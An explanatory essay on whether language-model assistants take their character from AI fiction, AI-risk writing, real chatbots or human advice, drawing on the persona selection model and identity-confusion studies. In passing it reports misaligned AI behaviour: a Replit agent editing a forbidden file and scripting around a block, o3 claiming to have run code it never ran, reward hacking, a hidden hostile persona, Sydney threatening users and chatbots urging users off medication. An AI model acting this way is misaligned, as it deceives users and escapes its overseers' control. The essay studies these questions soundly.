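# Do Language-Model Assistants Model Themselves on Fictional AIs, AI-Risk Writing or Real Assistants?

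## What the question asks and the background it needs

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on neural networks trained to predict text. Developers use a hidden prompt or training examples to make the network act as a helpful AI assistant. That instruction leaves much of the character undefined, including how the assistant regards being switched off, whether it would lie to spare someone's feelings, and what it thinks of the company that built it. The network can fill in the rest only from the developer's examples and the text in its training corpus.

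That corpus contains several possible sources for the assistant's character: murderous computers from films and novels, essays warning that AI systems may deceive their makers, reviews and transcripts of real chatbots, and a large amount of text in which people give each other advice. Which of these the assistant takes after matters for practical as well as scientific reasons, because researchers now filter, rewrite and add training text to try to change its character.

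### From text predictor to assistant

Developers train these systems in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in a very large corpus of books, news, code and forum threads. Formally, the model is a conditional probability distribution, P(next token | all tokens so far). To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The model at this stage is called a base model, and it has no character of its own. It continues the text it is given, such as half a recipe or half a story about two rivals for a job. To continue the story well, it must keep track of what each rival wants and knows.

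A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. Someone starts a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", puts a real request in the user's part, and has the model continue with the reply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early version that used fourteen sample conversations to set the tone. Post-training makes this method dependable. Developers run the model on many such dialogues and adjust its parameters to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Between pretraining and post-training, some developers add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text or on synthetic documents, which a model wrote for use as training data. (Others use "midtraining" to mean the last part of pretraining.) Most of the text a model is trained on comes from pretraining. The larger models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder,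 Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) were pretrained on 500 billion tokens and then trained on 300,000 short conversations.

Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, distinguish the network from the Assistant, the character whose replies the network writes in a chat. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of their post, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology people discuss sensibly although he does not exist. The difference between network and Assistant shows when the chat format is missing. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers for user and assistant, it treated the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and filled in the rest of the file instead of writing a poem. It is therefore better to ask what sort of character the network writes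 when the Assistant's turn comes than whether the network thinks it is HAL 9000.

### The persona selection model

The most explicit current answer is the persona selection model. It holds that during pretraining, a model learns to simulate a wide range of personas based on the real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems in its corpus. It also holds that post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. A persona here is a character a model can write as, with consistent traits, values and style. Its style can still vary with the setting. Minder and colleagues give the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends while remaining one persona.

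Marks and colleagues also put the idea in terms of probability. After pretraining there is a spread of hypotheses about who the Assistant might be, and each training reply acts as evidence among them, roughly by Bayes' rule:

P(persona | reply) ∝ P(reply | persona) × P(persona)

An example with invented numbers shows why the pretraining text might still matter after this training. Suppose the starting weights are 60% for a sincere helper, 20% for an openly hostile machine and 20% for a hostile machine that hides its hostility. Developers train on a courteous reply that the sincere helper and the hidden hostile machine would each give nine times in ten, and the openly hostile machine one time in ten. The weights become about 73% for the sincere helper, 3% for the openly hostile machine and 24% for the hidden one. The sincere helper still outweighs the hidden hostile machine by three to one,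 and further replies of that kind will not change the ratio. When the training examples fit two characters equally well, the ratio between them depends on the starting weights, which come from the pretraining text. This example is idealised. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict reading, on which post-training only reweights existing hypotheses, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

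They don't claim the general idea as their own, and the work of each writer they credit bears on the choice of sources. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. Type A believed one set of propositions, type B believed another, and type O believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 of the encyclopedia's articles without author labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted type A, 33% fitted type B, and 36% fitted only type O, so it had not averaged the authors together. A simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for type A, the network produced type-A propositions 89% of the time.

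By analogy, a corpus full of both rogue machines and polite chatbots yields a network that can write as either, not necessarily an assistant that is a little of each. Whatever selects the author the network writes as then matters as much as the number of pages each author wrote. Real models are messier, as Andreas says. Minder and colleagues describe the finished Assistant as an assembly of fragments from many speakers, so its manners could come from one source and its fears from another.

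In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described chatbots as playing a character that the prompt sets up and the conversation keeps revising. The available characters come from the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in the training corpus, so a user can steer a chatbot into playing a rejected lover or a rogue AI that attacks humans to protect itself. They took the terms "simulator" for the network and "simulacra" for its characters from the pseudonymous writer janus. They also argued that a model plays a knowledgeable AI assistant well because its corpus contains many examples of such behaviour.

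nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, saw a gap in the same place. When developers first asked a base model to write the part of a helpful AI assistant, no such thing existed for the corpus to describe. The character was badly underspecified, and later models filled it in partly from what people had meanwhile written about earlier ones. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Accurate, patient answers were always abundant, but people wrote them, and what was missing was a machine of this kind giving them.

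### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues leave open whether fully understanding the Assistant would let anyone predict everything an AI assistant does. They describe a spectrum of views. On the operating-system view, the network is a neutral engine, and any goals belong to the character running on it. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster that commentators draw wearing a friendly mask, the network has alien goals of its own and could stop playing the Assistant when that served those goals. A router view lies between. For example, post-training for user engagement might produce a simple mechanism that switches personas until one holds the user's attention, although none of the personas has that aim. They add that, even without a hidden agent, the network might be writing a story around the Assistant, possibly one in which a helpful machine goes bad.

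An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how hard these views are to separate. They wrote a message in the user's voice in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, then had the network supply the result. In the example they print, the network assigned a probability of 88% to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across many variants, the base model stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences had therefore influenced text that the Assistant was not writing. On the shoggoth view, these could be the network's own preferences, while on the operating system view, they could be the Assistant's traits spreading into everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues do not think the experiment settles the matter.

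The answer limits what any study of training text can find. If post-training creates a habit from scratch by rewarding it, the habit need not come from any character in the corpus, and counting stories will not explain it. If the story around the Assistant matters, fiction could influence the Assistant through its plots even where the Assistant resembles none of its characters. The answer may also change with time. Anthropic lists as an open question whether longer and heavier post-training will make future systems less persona-like. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the model's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. In April 2026, though, nostalgebraist wrote that assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent, in a post whose title calls these "subjective observations". Both reports are impressions rather than measurements.

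### What the assistant treats as true of itself

The assistant self-concept is what the model treats as true of the Assistant. It can be observed in three ways: in what the model writes about itself, in how it acts when the prompt identifies it as an AI, and in how the network represents the Assistant internally. There are good reasons to expect that these three will often disagree.

Statements are the easiest side to train directly. In an afternoon, a developer can train a model to give a stock answer about feelings, and that answer then reveals little beyond the developer's policy. Marks and colleagues warn that such training could even make the sides diverge, because the network might come to represent the Assistant as someone who believes one thing and has to say another.

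A model can describe itself correctly when asked and still contradict that description when the subject is something else. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model in charge of a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Both answers read as if a human were speaking. A model may also lack the skill to behave like the character it represents. For example, a network that represents the Assistant as good at arithmetic may still get a sum wrong.

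Evidence from a model's internal representations can also be biased. Marks and colleagues point out that features a model carries over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it acquires later. If so, researchers will find a disproportionate number of the pretraining features and overestimate how much of the Assistant comes from the pretraining corpus.

A model may also have no single self-concept for the three sides to agree on. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot playing the game never actually chooses an object at the start, so if the user regenerates its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well. A model's answer to "what are you like?" may likewise be one sample from a range of possible answers.

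### Four classes of text

The candidate sources fall into four classes. The examples are invented.

| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI fiction | Stories, scripts and plot summaries with an invented AI character | "Mother-9 sealed the greenhouse doors and told the colonists it was for their own good." |
| AI-risk discussion | Non-fiction about how AI systems might deceive, seek power or escape control | "A system that expects retraining has a reason to behave well until its developers stop watching." |
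| Real-assistant text | Descriptions, reviews, documentation and transcripts of chatbots that exist | "I asked the chatbot to fix my spreadsheet. It apologised twice, then gave me a formula that worked." |
| Human-helper text | Text in which a human advises, teaches or assists someone | "Before you repaint the sill, scrape off the loose flakes and let the wood dry for two days." |

These classes of text overlap. An essay on AI risk may contain a short story, and a review may compare a chatbot to the Terminator. Human-helper text never mentions AI, so a keyword search for AI will miss all of it, even though it may be where the model learned how to help.

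### Prevalence, resemblance and influence

People who say that assistants "learned it from science fiction" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Prevalence is the share of a corpus that belongs to a class of text. It can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. In about 10% of their pretraining documents, Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person comments that judged the surrounding text by a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens, so they made up only about 0.55% of the tokens.

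Resemblance is how closely the Assistant matches the characters in a class of text. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI with this goal is a stock figure of AI-takeover scenarios, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged the goal. But the figure appears in both AI-risk discussion and fiction, so the match does not show which of the two it came from. The researchers' opening words also presupposed a secret goal, and the model supplied only the paperclips. Resemblance can even arise without copying, as when an assistant sounds like a good librarian because its developers rewarded courtesy.

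Influence is how much a text, or a class of texts, changes the behaviour of the trained model. The direct way to test it is to train the same model with and without the text and compare the results. People can agree about prevalence and still disagree about influence. For example, evhub, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, accepted nearly everything in nostalgebraist's essay except the idea that talking about possible future alignment problems has a substantial effect.

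A token count cannot measure a text's influence on a model, because the same text can have different effects at different stages of training. Minder and colleagues trained one model with comments spread through pretraining and another with the same comments held back until its final stage. Both models learned to predict the same text, token for token. On moral dilemmas that neither had trained on, the model with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The model with late comments put learning and creativity first, as did models that had never seen the comments. The late comments were better than the early ones at making a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. The benefits of the comments also shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the persona in them. The comments were written for the study, each was introduced by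 a special assistant token, and the models had only 3 billion parameters, so the sizes of the effects are weak evidence about the influence of novels.

Anyone deciding which texts in a corpus to count therefore needs all three quantities. Resemblance suggests which documents to look for and which behaviours to test. A training experiment measures how a given amount of text, at a given stage of training, affects those behaviours. Prevalence shows how far that amount is from the amount in a developer's actual corpus. Without it, readers could wrongly assume that a strong result from a corpus with an unusually large share of robot stories also applies to ordinary training data.

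## Four candidate sources and what each predicts

Few people who argue about where the Assistant comes from defend a single source. In one post, Marks and colleagues use films, earlier chatbots and ordinary people to explain different behaviours. The four hypotheses are still worth stating separately, because there are different reasons to believe each one and different observations would count against it. A competing hypothesis to all four is that post-training makes the character and the pretraining text matters little.

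### AI fiction

AI fiction is a candidate source because developers teach the network, early in post-training, that the Assistant is an AI. If the network builds its characters out of those in its corpus, as the persona selection model holds, it should then draw on whatever the corpus contains about how AIs behave, much of which is fiction. Marks and colleagues, who make this argument, name the Terminator and HAL 9000 as bad role models. They also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make as many paperclips as possible.

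Fiction also resembles a chat transcript, in which the model writes one speaker's lines. Screenplays and novels contain many lines that machines speak to people, and they cover situations that software manuals leave out, such as a ship's computer overhearing the crew decide to disconnect it.

However, fictional robots seldom behaved as developers wanted the Assistant to. HAL runs a spacecraft and the Terminator has a body and weapons, whereas an assistant in its basic form can only answer messages. Screenwriters also often gave their machines stiff, over-exact speech that would have annoyed customers. A network that copied such characters faithfully would have made a poor chatbot, and post-training would have pushed it away from them.

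AI fiction also includes good AIs. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a post by a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, mentions thousands of stories about good AIs and thousands about bad ones. An assistant that took after a loyal ship's computer would support the fiction hypothesis just as much as one that took after HAL. Some traits that developers want are rare in both kinds of story. Marks and colleagues list comfort with shutdown, comfort with having no lasting memory, and the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself. An assistant with those traits probably got them from its developers.

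### AI-risk discussion

Non-fiction about dangerous AI probably takes up less of the corpus than fiction does, but the AIs it describes resemble the Assistant more closely. HAL is never post-trained, but in an essay about deceptive AI, developers reward a system for some answers, test it, and discuss replacing it, much as real developers do with Claude or ChatGPT. When a prompt describes a safety test, the closest match in the corpus may well be an essay about safety tests.

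Some people worry that predictions of AI systems turning on their makers could help produce systems that do, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. The AI Futures Project doesn't share the worry, and knows of only one person, the researcher Alex Turner, who is trying to put the effect to good use. According to nostalgebraist, people have described the ways an AI could harm us in great and imaginative detail but treated the virtues they want it to have as an afterthought. This matters because a text predictor can continue a detailed scene more easily than a vague description of good character.

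One reader in the thread under nostalgebraist's essay suggested that the source might change as models improve. A weak model might best match earlier chatbots, while a strong one, trained on a corpus full of reports about how powerful AI has become, might better match the superintelligence described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk. The reader gave this a "decently low" chance. The main evidence was that the first ChatGPT did not act like a paperclip maximiser, although people had been writing about paperclip maximisers for years. But as another reader pointed out, developers have since moved towards training models on automatically scored tasks. That could explain a change in behaviour even if essays had no effect.

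AI-risk writing as a whole could influence assistants even if any single piece has little effect. The AI Futures Project calls its own scenario a drop in the ocean of training text, which is a fair reason for one writer not to worry but doesn't settle what all such writing does together. Essays could also influence a network even though they rarely contain an AI speaking for it to imitate, because networks can act on descriptions alone. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a network on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the network to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training included no examples of the assistant doing so.

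### Human-helper text

Most text is by people and about people. Marks and colleagues build on this with an argument that depends more on simplicity than on the amount of text. Post-training rewards conversation like that of a helpful, knowledgeable and ethical person. A pretrained network already has elaborate machinery for predicting such people, so adapting it is simpler than building a new kind of agent from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses in different vertebrates.

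Chowdhury and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made mistakes when copying a number from the screen by hand. These excuses sound like a human programmer's and would be odd coming from a film robot.

Displays of emotion are harder to trace to one source. While playing Pokémon, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if in a panic, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues doubt that developers would reward this, and suggest that the network predicted how a human in that position would feel. But the panic could also come from fictional AIs, since characters such as C-3PO panic too. Elsewhere in the post, Marks and colleagues say that emotions developers don't shape in training would probably mimic those common in pretraining text, especially the emotions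 of earlier assistants.

Human text is also a poor guide to the parts of an assistant's situation that no human shares, such as having ten thousand copies at work at once. If human-helper text were the main source, the network would have to rely on the closest human experience, so it might write about retraining as if it were brainwashing and about shutdown as if it were death. An assistant that begs its developers not to switch it off could therefore have got the idea from frightened people in novels or memoirs rather than from HAL.

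### The first assistants had no model to copy

The chatbot character goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. *Signifier flotation devices* (2025), a blog post that draws on nostalgebraist's essay, says the character began with researchers who wanted to use language models to study the alignment of much more capable systems that did not exist yet, rather than with a plan for a product. The post describes the result as a "generally intelligent sci-fi robot". On this account, the first assistant prompt was a short piece of AI fiction written by the researchers.

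nostalgebraist's point that the corpus then described no such assistant holds even for the nearest candidates. Film robots had the drawbacks already described, and Alexa and the chat windows of banks were polite but could do very little. The developers specified that the character was helpful, honest and harmless. When users asked about anything else, such as what it enjoyed or remembered, the network had to make something up. This gap is the "void" of the essay's title.

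Developers then deepened it, in nostalgebraist's view, by having the character describe itself as a next-token predictor. This description is circular, because if the Assistant is whatever a text predictor would produce, the network can predict what the Assistant would write only by predicting what a predictor would write. nostalgebraist traces most of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants either to a choice someone made early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or to the network filling in what nobody had specified. A count of training texts is relevant mainly to the qualities that the network filled in.

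In the comments under nostalgebraist's essay, Richard Ngo replied that people are in the same position. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and works it out over the years. Chris Leong thought the void had shrunk because developers now put much more effort into writing detailed specifications for their models. Marks and colleagues describe one of these, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as partly an attempt to create a new archetype for AI assistants. Leong's point makes the argument less applicable to recent models but doesn't affect its account of 2021. As a test, another reader proposed training a model to match the writings of a real person, such as Abraham Lincoln, instead of a short list of virtues. If the familiar oddities disappeared, that would suggest that the usual character's lack of detail had caused them.

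### Real-assistant text and the feedback between generations

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the web began to fill with text that it had lacked about how real AI assistants behave. Users post their conversations with each new chatbot, journalists review it, researchers publish tests of it, and programmers paste its answers into forums. Crawlers collect those pages for the next training corpus. When developers tell a model trained on that corpus that it is an AI assistant, those pages describe the closest match in its training data. Users then post their conversations with the new model, and those pages can be collected too.

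Marks and colleagues suggest that this may gradually form a concept of an AI assistant that later models build on. In a comment under nostalgebraist's essay, janus goes further and claims that the traces of earlier language models influence new ones more than any particular discussion does.

janus gives the example of Sydney, the internal name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for threatening users and declaring its love for them. Suppose networks trained on later text tend to play Sydney when they act as chatbots, and developers respond by penalising any mention of Sydney. The network would keep its knowledge of Sydney but learn to hide it, and this habit may spread to other subjects. People would notice the evasions and write about them, so the next training corpus would contain the idea that all chatbots are secretly Sydney. janus would rather have developers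 train the model to discuss Sydney openly and explain how it differs.

This is a thought experiment, and another reader's evidence for it was a single conversation in which Gemini appeared to play the part. Still, it shows how feedback can hide the origin of a trait. If the researchers of 2021 took some of the Assistant's manners from science fiction, a model trained today could learn them from ChatGPT transcripts, even if its developers removed every novel from its corpus.

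The feedback also makes two of the classes overlap. A paper on how a particular Claude model deceived its testers is both real-assistant text and AI-risk discussion. An expert the AI Futures Project consulted thought such papers were more worrying than general talk about "AIs", because a later model might identify with the model named in the paper. The group adds that this may be part of why unwanted personalities have been hard to remove from Grok, xAI's chatbot.

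The main weakness of the hypothesis is that chatbots could resemble each other because the people who rate answers at every company like the same things, such as apologies and bulleted lists. A resemblance is better evidence when nobody would have wanted it, as when another company's model identifies itself as ChatGPT. Even then, the company may have used ChatGPT's answers as post-training data, in which case pretraining may have played no part.

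### The case for post-training

The AI Futures Project wrote its post for readers who feared that its AI takeover scenario might help cause a takeover. It argues that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's values. Claude 4, then the current version, mostly behaved like the helpful and honest assistant its developers had trained, and not much like the Terminator. It seemed to share its parent company's interest in altruism and animal rights, although most people who write online care less about these and most fictional robots have other interests. Even its faults, such as flattery, seemed to come more from what post-training had rewarded than from anything in the pretraining text.

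Claude's concern for animals is weaker evidence than it seems. In nostalgebraist's mocking sketch of life at an AI company, a developer is surprised to discover this concern, and no colleague can explain it. If the sketch is roughly accurate, the network may have inferred that a kind and thoughtful character would care about animals, and only its pretraining text could have supported that inference.

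In its other argument, the group expects training on problems with checkable answers, such as code and mathematics, to produce a drive to succeed that doesn't come from any story. Its example is an AI agent at the software company Replit that was instructed not to edit a certain file. The agent edited the file anyway, wrote a separate script to get around a block, and then tried to persuade users to make the edit for it. The group cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch that such training would grow from between 1 and 10% of computing to 50% by 2026. It admits that it knows of no formal argument linking a training stage's share of computing to how much that stage shapes a model's values.

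evhub, commenting under nostalgebraist's essay, put the same view in terms of bits, where each bit doubles the odds. In a toy model with one good persona and one bad one, extra discussion of misalignment might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits. Post-training applies vastly more pressure than that. With invented figures, two bits towards the bad persona multiply its odds by 4, while twenty bits towards the good one multiply the good persona's odds by about a million. The essays hardly register.

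Another reader in the thread under nostalgebraist's essay replied that many characters would pass the same post-training, including some that only pretend. Post-training cannot distinguish between such characters, as in the earlier example of the sincere helper and the hidden hostile machine, so the two bits from the corpus would still count in full. The dispute is therefore about how many different characters fit the training examples, and evhub's toy model assumes that only one does. Vivek Hebbar doubted that real training follows Bayes' rule closely enough for such calculations to apply, and guessed that post-training pressure at best halves the worry.

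In 2025, before he co-wrote the account of the persona selection model, Marks largely agreed with evhub. He argued that developers will sometimes accidentally reward bad conduct, such as writing a program with the expected test results typed in, and that positive text about AI will not make such conduct fit a good character. He expected post-training to provide most of the assurance in any case. In the later post, Marks and colleagues are more hopeful about adding good role models to the training text, and they describe the evidence on what post-training can create as mixed. In one study, networks struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data. In another, small networks seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

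A reader of the AI Futures Project's post replied differently, arguing that when a situation is far enough from what post-training covered, the network imitates characters from pretraining. The reader's example was chatbots that encourage deluded users and tell them to sleep less and stop taking their medication, as Iago or Littlefinger, the schemer in *Game of Thrones*, might do to a victim. Both characters are manipulative human advisers, so if the reader is right, the example suggests that assistants draw on writing about humans rather than on robot stories. The AI Futures Project could instead explain the behaviour as flattery that post-training had rewarded.

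### How the source can change with the situation

Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different situations. A simple formula shows why that matters. It applies Bayes' rule to classes of text, where the earlier example applied it to personas:

weight of class k in context c = p(k) × f(k, c) ÷ the sum of p(j) × f(j, c) over all classes j

Here p(k) is the prior share of class k, the fraction of the network's stock of characters that comes from that class. The fit, f(k, c), is the probability of the evidence in context c if the character comes from class k. That evidence includes the prompt, the conversation so far and the label "AI assistant".

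The numbers below are invented. The first context is a polite chat about a spreadsheet. In the second, the Assistant learns from a company's email that an engineer will shut it down that evening.

| Class | Prior share | Fit in a polite chat | Weight in a polite chat | Fit in a shutdown plot | Weight in a shutdown plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fiction | 0.10 | 0.02 | 6% | 0.3 | 54% |
| AI-risk discussion | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3% | 0.3 | 27% |
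| Real-assistant text | 0.05 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Human-helper text | 0.80 | 0.01 | 22% | 0.01 | 14% |

For AI fiction in the polite chat, the product is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, which is about 6% of the four products' total of 0.036. In the shutdown plot, the product for AI fiction is 0.03, which is about 54% of the total of 0.0555.

Both columns of weights use the same corpus, but the leading source changes from real-assistant text to AI fiction. Human-helper text makes up four fifths of the corpus and leads in neither context. Someone who studies ordinary chats could therefore conclude that science fiction hardly matters, while someone who studies shutdown scenarios concludes that it dominates, and both could be right about the same model. The AI Futures Project's remark about Claude and the Terminator concerns everyday behaviour, while its critics have rarer situations in mind.

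AI fiction outweighs AI-risk discussion by two to one in both contexts, because the example assumes that the two sources fit each context equally well and differ only in their prior shares. An experimenter therefore can't use a shutdown plot like this one to tell which of them a model is drawing on. That would take a situation that suits one much better than the other, such as a mutiny aboard a starship or a dry memo about reward functions.

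The formula can also estimate the effect of filtering. If developers removed half of the AI fiction, its weight in the shutdown plot would fall from 54% to 37%, and the weight of AI-risk discussion, which covers the same kind of event, would rise from 27% to 37%.

The formula simplifies a good deal by treating overlapping classes as separate and giving each class a single fit, even though a class contains many different characters. A class's prior share may also differ from its prevalence, because a network may learn more from one vivid, often-quoted scene than from a thousand dull pages. Post-training would add further evidence, which would be strongest in contexts that resemble the training conversations.

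### What each hypothesis predicts

A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay proposed an experiment that would isolate the effect of real-assistant text by pretraining several networks on text up to different years, turning each into an assistant, and comparing the results. Another commenter warned that good text from before 2015 may be too scarce, and that finding conversations for post-training is also a problem. The earliest open collection this commenter knew of appeared six months after ChatGPT's launch, so training on it could give a network the mannerisms of chatbots that postdate its pretraining text.

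Each row of the table lists the results we would expect from each kind of evidence if that row's source were the main one. "Probes" are measurements of a network's internal representations.

| Main source | Self-reports | Story references | Internal probes | Training experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fiction | The Assistant compares itself to invented AIs or describes itself in their terms | Frequent, especially in scenes with a plot | Representations of fictional AIs are active while the Assistant speaks | Adding or removing AI stories changes behaviour more than the same amount of AI-risk essays does |
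| AI-risk discussion | The Assistant uses the field's vocabulary, such as "misaligned" or "reward hacking" | Thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser, more than characters such as HAL | Representations of testing and deception become active when the prompt mentions AI | Removing the essays changes behaviour in safety tests and hardly affects ordinary chats |
| Real-assistant text | The Assistant sometimes gives an older chatbot's name or repeats its stock phrases | Few, with more mentions of earlier chatbots | The Assistant's representation lies close to those of named chatbots | Networks pretrained on text from before late 2022 become noticeably different assistants |
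| Human-helper text | The Assistant slips into "we humans" or claims a body or a career | No preference for stories about AI over other stories | The Assistant's representation lies close to those of human advisers, in the base model too | Changing the text about AI has little effect, and changing the human advice has a large one |
| Post-training (the rival view) | Answers follow the developer's policy and change when it changes | Few, and further training removes them | The representations that matter most are absent from the base model | Differences due to pretraining text disappear after ordinary post-training |

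## Asking models what they are

The predictions about self-reports are the easiest to check, because anyone can ask a model what it is. The answers people have collected point to three of the four classes of text. Some models say they are another company's chatbot, some describe themselves as human, and some compare themselves to a film robot when a question invites it. AI-risk discussion hardly appears, apart from the paperclip goal that researchers elicited from Claude Opus 4.

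### Models that give another chatbot's name

In a well-known case, users asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which model it was, and it answered that it was ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem*. Researchers call this identity confusion. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models using 77 identity questions and found identity confusion in 7 (26%). The post *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 38 of 102 models (37%) named a different model at least once in 56 queries. The largest sweep, in *Who do LLMs self identify as*, covered 190 models and put the share at about 60%.

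The rise in these figures may not reflect a real trend, because all three studies count a model as confused if it slips even once, and more questions give it more chances to slip. If a model gives a wrong name in 1% of its answers, independently each time, the chance of catching it at least once in n answers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 43% for 56 answers and 96% for the 320 answers in the largest sweep, which asked eight short questions in eight languages, five times each. The median model in that sweep gave a wrong name in under 1% of answers, but the rate over all models was about 8%, so most models do this rarely or never and a few do it often.

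Even a model that usually gives a wrong name for itself may not be copying any one assistant. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time, but it used more than a dozen names, and the most common made up less than half of its wrong answers. By contrast, when several Kimi models, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100% of the time.

Indirect questions produce much higher rates of false identity claims. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) asked 16 models questions such as which organisation a detective in a low-budget film would name as the model's maker. If the model dodged, a second model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. The share of conversations containing a direct false claim ranged from 0% to 82% across models, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest. Most of these claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Including hedged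 and role-played answers raises MiniMax-M2.5's rate to 96%, but a question that asks for a detective story will get some fictional answers. A language model graded the answers, and a partial check by hand found it inconsistent about which claims were direct, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

### Web text or another model's answers

A model that gives the wrong name for itself may have learned it from web pages or from another assistant's answers that a developer used in post-training, a form of distillation. Both are real-assistant text, but someone who counts documents in a pretraining corpus may find only the web pages.

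In the early cases, models probably learned the wrong name from web pages. According to *Who do LLMs self identify as*, when ChatGPT was the only assistant that the web described in any detail, virtually any model trained as an assistant would claim that OpenAI had made it. iFlytek, a Chinese company, gave a similar explanation when its Spark model directed a user to an OpenAI link. The wrong name can also depend on the language of the question. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. The name DeepSeek may also have come from web pages, since Anthropic has little obvious reason to train Claude on DeepSeek's answers, and Chinese text from a chatbot is quite likely to be DeepSeek's.

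Distillation may explain why some newer models misidentify themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to collect Claude's answers, in three campaigns totaling some 16 million exchanges. The allegation comes from a competitor, in a post that also argues for export controls on chips, but it is consistent with the tendency of Moonshot's Kimi to call itself Claude. It doesn't explain every case, since Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus and StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash also made flatly wrong claims in 74% and 66% of Krishna and Jain's conversations, and neither company is among the three accused.

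Li and colleagues compared the word patterns in different models' outputs and found that the confused models wrote differently from one another. They concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations and not the result of any reuse of other models. Their test would detect a renamed copy of ChatGPT, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a model trained on some of ChatGPT's answers could pick up the name and still write in its own way.

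A more informative test is whether a model that calls itself Claude also talks like Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, given an empty system prompt on July 17, 2026, called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The experimenters then told several models "You are Claude" and looked for Claude's habits of speech. Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its responses. Kimi did so in 11%, whether or not it had been told it was Claude. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had not called itself Claude unprompted, yet the instruction raised its rate from 12% to 42%. When told it was Claude, GLM also wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of responses, compared with Claude's 1%, so it had evidently learned a stereotype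 of how Claude talks. The experimenters picked these phrases by hand, so the result is exploratory, but it is a reason not to infer a model's character from the name it gives itself.

The same post describes separate probes in which Ryan Greenblatt began Kimi K3's reply for it and got it to write Claude's dated version identifiers. Claude doesn't give these identifiers when it describes itself, but they appear in programmers' code and in records of calls to Claude, so they fit either route. OLMo may be a better model for settling the matter. Its post-trained versions tend to call themselves ChatGPT, and its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data, so anyone can search each stage for the name.

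### Claims to be human

Some of the human-like self-descriptions mentioned earlier are weaker evidence than others. Popular science uses phrases like "our ancestors" to explain evolution, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have reproduced the phrase without treating the Assistant as human. Much the same is true of two milder habits that Marks and colleagues mention, where assistants "chuckle" at a joke or offer to take "another look" at some code.

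Two claims are harder to explain away because they are about the Assistant itself. Claude, while running a vending machine, said it would deliver products in person wearing a navy blazer, and o3 said it had a MacBook Pro. No shop owner wants software to promise delivery in person, so it is hard to see why a developer would have rewarded Claude's claim.

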